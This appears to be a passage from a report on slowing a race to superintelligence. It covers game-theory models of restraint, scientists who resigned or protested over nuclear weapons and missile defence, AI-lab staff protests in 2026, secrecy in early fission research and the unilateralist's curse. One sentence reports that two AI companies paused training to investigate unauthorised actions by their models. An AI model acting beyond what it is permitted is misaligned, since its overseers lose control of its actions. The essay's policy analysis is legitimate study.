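Many people expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts this and argues that it gives governments a reason not to race, assuming they understand the stakes and want above all to survive. Rivals who believed they were about to lose their independence might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of an AI that could defeat the world's armies would be terrible, and the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over their own country.

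The argument shows that a race could be disastrous for the winner, but not that stopping alone is wise. In one of the paper's own examples, a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about its own survival, it will go ahead. It would abstain only if it thought its restraint would bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

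As in any stag hunt, the trust needed for a halt depends on how bad it is to halt alone. Suppose a mutual halt is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and halting alone 0, which fits the preferences described in *The Manhattan Trap*. Halting is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also halts is above about 11 per cent. But if halting alone means being conquered and is worth −20, that chance has to be above 72 per cent. The paper is right that a terrible race makes cooperation more attractive, but fear of conquest makes it less attractive.

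A leader could try to reduce that fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use superior AI to threaten their survival. This restraint is narrower because the country would not have to build more slowly. Patell and Guest mainly wanted to prevent an attack on the United States, but such a promise would also lower enmity in the D/e formula, because coming second would be less frightening.

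The promise is hard to believe because it has to hold after the United States has become far more powerful, and perhaps after its leaders or their aims have changed. Reassurances are easy to give. Spending a large sum to show sincerity does not help much either, since an aggressive government would spend it too. Such a government has more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is strong enough to dominate them.

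In principle, penalties work better when they fall only on a government that breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a dominant power might take them back by force, or no longer need them.

They concluded that it would be very hard to make the promise credible to a rival who was certain that the United States wanted to exploit dominance and would achieve it. Real rivals are probably less certain, so the promise need only make them confident enough not to start a war. Governments have also tried to reduce such fears through graduated reciprocation, making small concessions and inviting the other side to make its own in return.

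### Assumptions that carry the results

The D/e formula assumes a race with a single winner, whose precautions alone decide whether disaster occurs. If losing teams also run dangerous tests, a careful winner cannot protect everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied this case and found that competitors generally took less care, because each got only part of the benefit of its own precautions. The formula also assumes that every team gives up the same amount of speed for a given amount of safety. A company that found a way to make its systems safe with less delay could take more care than its lead would otherwise allow, and rivals might copy the method out of self-interest.

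Many models also assume identical competitors, which makes them poorly suited to studying one that differs from the rest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to AGI, has two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. The paper notes that a real race may have more players, and that they may invest different amounts in safety. For example, the advantage of stepping aside can disappear when a third team enters.

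*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams know how safe they are, which is perhaps its least realistic assumption. In the model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.4 has exactly a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and its rivals can work out what it has chosen. No AI company can measure its safety that precisely. A company might slow down, lose its lead and find that its precautions did little. A rival that cannot see those precautions also has no reason to believe they exist.

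## Did scientists achieve more by leaving or by staying to argue?

An individual scientist has far less to bargain with than the companies and states in those models, and Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives reasons to doubt that either leaving or staying to argue will work. A firm notices when customers leave, because it loses their money, but a laboratory can often replace a physicist who quits. Hirschman also described officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government and became its resident dissenters, whose objections were so predictable that colleagues could discount them.

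None of the best-known objectors stopped a weapon, whether they left or stayed to argue. Those who stayed came closer to changing a decision, in 1949 over the hydrogen bomb and perhaps in 1962 over nuclear tests. The scientists who left changed almost nothing at the time, but some campaigned for decades afterwards.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in February 1939 that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying not to think about it, because he thought scientists should not work on weapons. The German conquest of Poland changed his mind. He reasoned that if Hitler got the bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. Rotblat began experiments in Liverpool, and early in 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort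 to build the bomb, at its Los Alamos laboratory.

At Los Alamos, Rotblat saw how far away a bomb was even with America's huge resources, and began to doubt that Germany could build one. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat remembered feeling that this betrayed an ally who was losing thousands of soldiers every day. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut, then asked to leave late that year when he learned that they had given up.

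The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then accused Rotblat of spying and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat supposedly planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a security rule by visiting a friend in Santa Fe, but he could show that the agents had invented conversations. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland, and he really was worried about her. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, after a box holding his research notes and letters disappeared from a train. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he learned in March 1945 that the Nazis had murdered his wife.

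Holdren (2005), in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. His departure caused no known delay, and the first test took place less than seven months after he sailed. His silence also kept him from slowing the work by setting an example for colleagues. Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division, had organised meetings about the bomb's effect on the world and argued for demonstrating it somewhere uninhabited. He did not know that Rotblat had left. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, quotes Wilson wondering, decades later, why no scientist had left when Germany was defeated, and regretting that he had not done so.

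Back in Britain, Rotblat moved into medical physics. In 1955 he signed a manifesto against nuclear war by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, and in 1957 he helped start the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Pugwash's early influence is unlikely to have depended on the story of his resignation, because he first explained publicly why he had left in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), when Pugwash was 28 years old. Colleagues who had stayed at Los Alamos also joined Pugwash. His departure probably had more effect on what he did with his career than on how governments received him.

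### Refusing to help at all

Lise Meitner, who had published the explanation of fission with her nephew Otto Frisch in February 1939, refused to work on the bomb. When she was asked to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos, she answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* dates the invitation to 1943, and the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* to 1942. She stayed in Stockholm, where she had little support for her research, and gave up the chance to work with Frisch again. Her most valuable knowledge was already in print, so she could withhold only her labour, and the British team went without her. She claimed only that she had kept out of the work herself.

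Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publicly refused to give a researcher at an aircraft company a copy of a wartime paper that was useful for guided missiles. In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, Wiener (1947) replied that after Hiroshima nobody could treat handing over scientific information as innocent, and that he did not expect to publish any future work that militarists could misuse. He conceded that the company could get the paper from the government and that his protest was therefore only a formality. But he used the request to raise the issue, and he wanted other scientists to know his answer before they faced similar requests.

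Wiener gave up little by protesting, and his protest delayed nobody. Both superpowers were building intercontinental missiles within ten years of his letter's publication. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in an American socialist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Wiener soon doubted that scientists could suppress whole fields. In a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he warned that suppression would leave the development of automatic control to the least responsible engineers, and he put his hope in public understanding.

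### Appeals to Churchill, Roosevelt and Truman

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr advised the scientists at Los Alamos and never tried to stop their work, but he wanted to prevent the arms race he expected to follow. He proposed that Britain and America tell the Soviet Union about the project early and discuss joint control before anyone had used a bomb. In effect, he was asking the side that was ahead to move first, while it still had something to offer. He argued in a July 1944 memorandum that early consultation could build trust between the wartime allies. He later quoted the memorandum in an open letter to the United Nations, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has reproduced.

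Churchill kept Bohr waiting for five weeks and saw him for half an hour on 16 May 1944. According to johnw's *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*, Bohr's son Aage said that Churchill lectured the two of them "like schoolboys". Roosevelt gave Bohr an hour and a half in August and seemed to like his ideas. Three weeks later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home and, in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), rejected Bohr's proposal and ordered enquiries to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and Groves thought Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet.

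Bush and the chemist James Conant drafted a similar plan, for an international body that could enter every atomic laboratory in the world. They predicted that the Soviets could otherwise have a bomb in three or four years. According to OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information, neither Bush nor Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, ever sent the plan to Roosevelt. Both men could reach the president easily, so access alone was not the obstacle.

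Bohr's approach might have failed even with Roosevelt's support. Soviet spies were already reporting from inside the project, so telling Stalin that it existed would have revealed little and might have won little trust. In 1946 the Soviet Union turned down an American plan for international control, though by then the bomb had been used and the two governments trusted each other less.

In the summer of 1945 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the bomb was used. James Franck, a German émigré, had joined on the condition that he could put his views to senior officials if America got the bomb first. He chaired a committee of seven, whose report of 11 June argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy international trust and start an arms race. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington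 the next day but could not see Stimson, so he left it with Stimson's office. On 16 June a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

Leo Szilard, who had earlier campaigned to keep fission research secret, then asked his colleagues to sign a petition. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, pointed out that the original justification for the bomb, defence against a German atomic attack, no longer applied. Two weeks later, seventy Chicago scientists signed a milder version, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. The signers sent it through official channels, and it reached Groves on 25 July. He held it until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad and never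 saw it, and the first bomb fell on 6 August. Groves was meanwhile looking for a way to act against Szilard. A letter printed in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows him asking Churchill's science adviser about one of Szilard's old meetings.

Sending the petition through official channels let the man who most wanted it to fail control its timing, but under wartime secrecy the signers had no lawful alternative. The defeat helped scientists organize. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* traces the Federation of American Scientists to groups that formed after these appeals failed. In 1946 the scientists' movement helped win civilian control of American atomic energy, a real change in policy, though it did not slow the building of bombs.

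### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Insiders had a much better chance in 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, and some American physicists wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and all eight members present advised against the programme.

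They disagreed about what to do instead. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build such a bomb, and hoped that its example might help limit war. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Fermi later testified that if the attempt to outlaw the bomb had failed, he would have gone ahead with regret. His position was close to a commitment that depended on what competitors did, while the six recommended restraint whatever the Soviets did.

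Both groups had considered what would happen if a rival cheated. Lamperti notes that Fermi and Rabi argued that other countries could detect a hydrogen bomb test without inspectors, so the pledge could be partly verified. All eight thought the United States had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb.

Three of the five atomic energy commissioners also opposed the crash programme, but the military chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted it. Truman handed the question to a committee of three senior officials, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead. Truman's question was reasonable, but it did not address whether the Russians' decision might depend on his, or how much America would lose by waiting to find out.

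Oppenheimer and his fellow committee member Conant considered resigning but stayed until their terms ended in 1952. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which one of the charges was his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. Lamperti thinks this may have been the most important charge. Oppenheimer suffered more for giving advice his government had asked for than Rotblat had for leaving during the war.

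### Would waiting have worked?

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his circle already understood what the weapon could do and would not have given it up. He thought they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and either way would have continued their own work and exploited the mistake as soon as they could.

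Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, asked how much such a mistake would have cost. In *The Advisors* (1976) he compared the dates of the actual tests:

| Date | Test | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | First American hydrogen bomb design | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | Large American atomic bomb, without the hydrogen design | 0.5 megatons |
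| August 1953 | Early Soviet design, only partly a hydrogen bomb | 0.4 megatons |
| November 1955 | First full Soviet hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the test of November 1952. If it had waited to begin until the Soviet test of August 1953 and worked at the same speed, it would have had a hydrogen bomb in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. York's worst plausible case also had America only a few months behind. In the meantime, America would have had a half-megaton atomic bomb and several times as many nuclear weapons as its rival, and York considered the risk small.

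Sakharov and York could both be right, since Sakharov was writing about whether the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint, and York about the risk to America if it hadn't. Together, their accounts suggest that waiting would probably not have stopped the Soviet bomb but would have done America little harm. Success would have meant a world without hydrogen bombs, and even failure might have delayed them by three years.

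Both accounts have weaknesses. Sakharov was a junior theorist in 1949 and had no access to Stalin. He had, however, been working on a Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948, which shows that Truman's announcement did not start the Soviet effort. His argument also depends on who was in power, and Stalin died in March 1953, five months before the Soviet test. York knew in hindsight when each side had succeeded. In early 1950 Truman could not rule out that the Soviets were ahead, and a few days before his decision the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to giving them secrets from Los Alamos. But the advisory committee had reached much the same conclusion as York without hindsight, by asking whether America could survive being second.

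### Working on the bomb while arguing against it

Hans Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. He had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during World War II, and in late 1949 the physicist Edward Teller asked him to return to help develop the bomb. Bethe nearly agreed, but declined after talking with friends about what would remain after a war with such weapons. In 1950 he argued against the bomb in *Scientific American* and joined other physicists in urging the United States to promise never to use it first.

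The Korean War began that June, and Bethe started to help, at first hoping to find that the bomb was impossible. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Bethe spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos. He said he went back because somebody else would do the work if he did not, and because he might still be a force for disarmament from inside. He later said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

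Bethe's refusal to work on the hydrogen bomb probably did little to hinder the programme, because it lacked a workable idea until 1951. His return probably helped it somewhat. He became an influential advocate of arms control, advising Eisenhower and making the technical case for a ban on nuclear tests. It is doubtful that he needed to work on the bomb to gain that influence, given how much standing his wartime work had already earned him.

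Sakharov never refused, but by the late 1950s he believed that fallout from testing was killing people. He estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths and injuries worldwide. In July 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists that tests would resume, Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would damage the test-ban talks and help the Americans. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests and told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and that October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb that he had helped design.

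In September 1962, two Soviet laboratories were about to test very similar bombs. Sakharov thought the second test would kill people for no purpose. He appealed to the minister in charge and telephoned Khrushchev, but the test went ahead, and Sakharov wept at his desk. He had more success that year with a colleague's idea for reviving the stalled test-ban talks. The idea was to ban all tests except those underground, which were hard to detect. The minister agreed to pass it on, and in August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty along those lines.

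Sakharov was proud of his part in the treaty, but how much he contributed is unclear. Western governments had already proposed a similar ban, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides. Sakharov was also asking less of Khrushchev than he had in his earlier protests, because the Soviet Union could keep testing underground. He could repeat his objections for years mainly because he was so valuable to the programme. The authorities removed him from weapons work only in 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad.

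### Parnas and the missile defence boycott

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Many of them feared that it would drive the Soviet Union to build more missiles. In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who had consulted for the military for over a decade, joined a panel on the system's software that paid its members $1,000 a day. He resigned within weeks. The Los Angeles Times reported that he was the first scientist known to have quit after the programme's office hired him (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*).

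Parnas set out his reasons in the eight short essays of *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He argued that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing beforehand what either would look like. Engineers could never test it in realistic conditions and would have no time to correct it during an attack. He said he had no objection to weapons work in general. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he gave his moral reason, saying that the public was being misled and that he did not want to take part in a fraud.

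Resigning gave Parnas a large audience, and in December 1985 he told a congressional committee that nobody could trust the "Star Wars" software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). He did not persuade his former panel, the Eastport Study Group (1986), which concluded that the software was within reach, though it wanted a more decentralised system to make the task manageable. His departure may have made that conclusion easier to reach, because the panel had lost its firmest sceptic.

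Other scientists organised a boycott. By May 1986 about 3,700 academics and 2,800 graduate students had pledged not to seek or accept money from the programme, including 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* quoted the programme's chief scientist as saying that the pledge would have no effect and that most signers worked in irrelevant fields. The programme's office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of that year and could fund only a tenth of them. It could therefore award its grants without the signers, though the boycott may have kept away some of the best physicists. If the chief scientist was right about their fields, many signers would never have applied for the money anyway.

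The signers also hoped to persuade the public and Congress to reject the programme. They wrote in their pledge, which the American Physical Society has published, that well-known universities would lend the programme legitimacy by taking part. Congress repeatedly gave Reagan less than he asked for, and the government never built the shield, but high costs, technical failures and the end of the Cold War explain this at least as well as the boycott does. Still, the campaign suggests that even when other scientists can easily do the work, the endorsement of those who refuse may be harder to replace.

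### Protest inside the AI companies

Staff at frontier AI developers have recently tried both leaving and staying to argue. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such work. More than 1,300 people had later signed. The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought had made it easier to sign.

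Szilard's signers had to get their petition past Groves, but the AI employees' bosses signed alongside them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that both companies welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment. Signing was therefore fairly safe. The signatures are also weaker evidence of what the companies would give up, because the statement asked for government action and committed no employer to anything. According to the statement, every company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

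John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, gave a more modest reason for signing. He thought the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, meaning that people at each company would know that people at the others thought so too. This could matter in a stag hunt, but a company needs to know what its rivals will do, and their employees' opinions are only a rough guide to that.

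Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he kept his OpenAI shares. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared the race would force it to. He also thought its staff sometimes worried too much about OpenAI and China.

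Within a day or so, Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of it, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's public resignation led colleagues who had decided to stay to speak up too. Rotblat's departure could not have had this effect because he had been forced to stay silent.

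There is much less evidence that either protest has slowed the work. Nolan linked pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the staff's concerns, but both companies also had their own reason to pause, because they were investigating unauthorised actions by their models. On 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. Amodei called publicly for pacing in the same month that Coxon resigned, but he had already signed the statement in July, so the resignation probably did not change his mind. *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* (Indulgexpress) reported that Coxon did not expect his departure to slow the race. He urged other researchers to stop telling themselves that it was "happening anyway" and to demand different conditions.

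## Can researchers slow a race by withholding what they know?

A scientist who resigns leaves behind everything the project has already learned. Someone who has just made a discovery has more power, because they can withhold it until another laboratory publishes the same thing. In 1939 a few physicists tried this to keep the research behind the atomic bomb from Nazi Germany. Biologists later took a different approach, postponing experiments they thought might be dangerous.

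### Szilard's campaign and the French reply

Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In such a reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists received him coolly. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. They also found secrecy alien to science.

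News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A bomb now seemed possible if each splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

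On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris, that physicists might need to hold back such results. He promised to send a cable if they agreed. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to have the journal hold the papers back. When the French report appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depended on that number.

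At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to help. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that the secret could be kept.

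Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard explained that those results concerned a different, harmless source of neutrons, but Joliot-Curie said he would publish anyway. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributed his refusal to one letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart collected other reasons that the French team later remembered. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. The team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and expected copies of any secret papers to reach Germany. It also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia.

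That last doubt made the choice a stag hunt for the French, who would have lost by holding back alone. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have reassured them. Instead, they published their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons in *Nature* on 22 April. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany, two groups of scientists wrote to ministries about uranium. Official research began in both countries.

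Successfully withholding the results would probably have gained months rather than years. The groups at Columbia and in Paris were the only ones doing this difficult experiment, although each believed laboratories everywhere were working on it. But two German chemists had discovered fission, and their colleagues could have measured the neutrons themselves once they thought to try.

### American self-censorship and the graphite measurement

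When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. The US government had a uranium committee, formed after Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, but it left secrecy to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that withholding work harmed a young physicist more than an established one, and he suggested a fund to compensate those who gave up publications.

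Researchers can hold back a result only if they recognise that it is dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report on the first step of the same process, by Berkeley researchers who had not seen the connection to fission.

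The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped a plan by Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. Breit asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which would decide whether to print them. Withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without any government order. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit as the German army was overrunning France that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. The journals kept Breit's promise, and the editor of the *Physical Review* sent the withheld papers off for publication in March 1946 (APS News, 2024).

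The most famous secret of that spring concerned graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Anderson and Fermi had found that graphite absorbs very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption. Germany gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

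Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt this. They compared measurements of how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a neutron, expressed in millibarns. The Columbia team had reported 3.0 and Bothe 7.5, close to the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. When the Americans repeated their experiment in 1942, they got 4.9. After correcting the measurements, Park and colleagues found that Bothe's graphite absorbed about 7.7 millibarns, and the graphite in the first American reactor about 4.1.

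The German graphite really was worse, mainly because it contained more boron. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle pointed out the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. In a February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurity but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. The steel industry was then short of coke, the raw material for graphite. The Americans had meanwhile found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania.

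The figure Fermi kept secret would have shown German physicists that pure carbon could work, as Werner Heisenberg had already predicted, but it would not have given them any pure carbon. Publishing it might have made them look harder for some in 1940. Preventing that would be a much smaller benefit than the one usually credited to Fermi's silence.

### What Flerov saw in the empty journals

Withholding research can also reveal that it exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded correctly that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Even *Time* magazine reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new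 research that was not secret.

Flerov's letter may have made little difference. According to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books (1995), it is unclear whether the letter would have been enough by itself, because Soviet intelligence already had a British report that a bomb was feasible. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942. The head of the secret police had at first suspected the report was a trap.

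Holloway also describes how an open publication helped the Soviets. Two of their physicists used a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee working in Britain, to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls had wondered whether to publish the paper.

By the summer of 1940, the purpose of secrecy had also changed. Szilard and his colleagues were hiding their results while working as fast as they could, so they meant their silence to slow Germany down rather than the race as a whole. To prevent the bomb altogether, they would have had to stop their research too.

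### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot-Curie could undo the plan by himself because secrecy needed every laboratory's cooperation. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied a general form of this problem. Suppose several people or groups can each take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want only the common good. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too favourable. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes a harmful mistake.

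If N groups each have a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly revealing a secret, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If one of the ten is certain not to reveal it, the chance falls only to 61 per cent. To bring it down to 10 per cent, every group would have to reduce its own chance to about 1 per cent. A laboratory that acts alone in keeping a secret therefore does little to protect it unless very few others could reveal it.

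The formula can overstate the danger when groups tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of wrongful publication would stay at 10 per cent. But groups in a race also compete. The French wanted credit and funding, and they expected others to publish first if they waited. Such motives make each group more likely to publish, and once one group decides to publish, the others no longer have a reason to wait.

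Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which asks people in this position to be less willing to act alone. They could discuss the decision with the others, although discussing a dangerous discovery may itself spread the secret. They could also consider why the others have kept quiet. A researcher's choice to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, and if everyone else has seen the same evidence and chosen not to, they may have had a good reason.

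*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply to the paper, calculates how much restraint such reasoning would require. If 15 researchers each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly, and good and harmful publications are equally likely and matter equally, a researcher who favours publishing should publish only about 15 per cent of the time. A majority vote works much better because individual errors tend to cancel out. Fermi roughly followed this rule in March 1939, when he said he would respect the majority's wish if it opposed publication.

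Deferring to others also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support their principle. Szilard would probably have lost a vote among leading physicists in January 1939, when most of them thought the danger remote. If he had deferred to them then, there would have been no campaign for them to join in March.

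### Biologists postpone their experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Other scientists feared that the bacterium might spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. His restraint alone could not have been a lasting safeguard, because by 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a simple gene-splicing method that many laboratories could use. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy asked Berg for help.

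In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. The signers included people who could have gained most by going ahead. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it.

The pause ended with a conference of about 140 people, mostly scientists, at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should still wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for the scientists it paid. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as the feared hazards did not appear. The pause did little harm to science, but it also may not have prevented any disaster.

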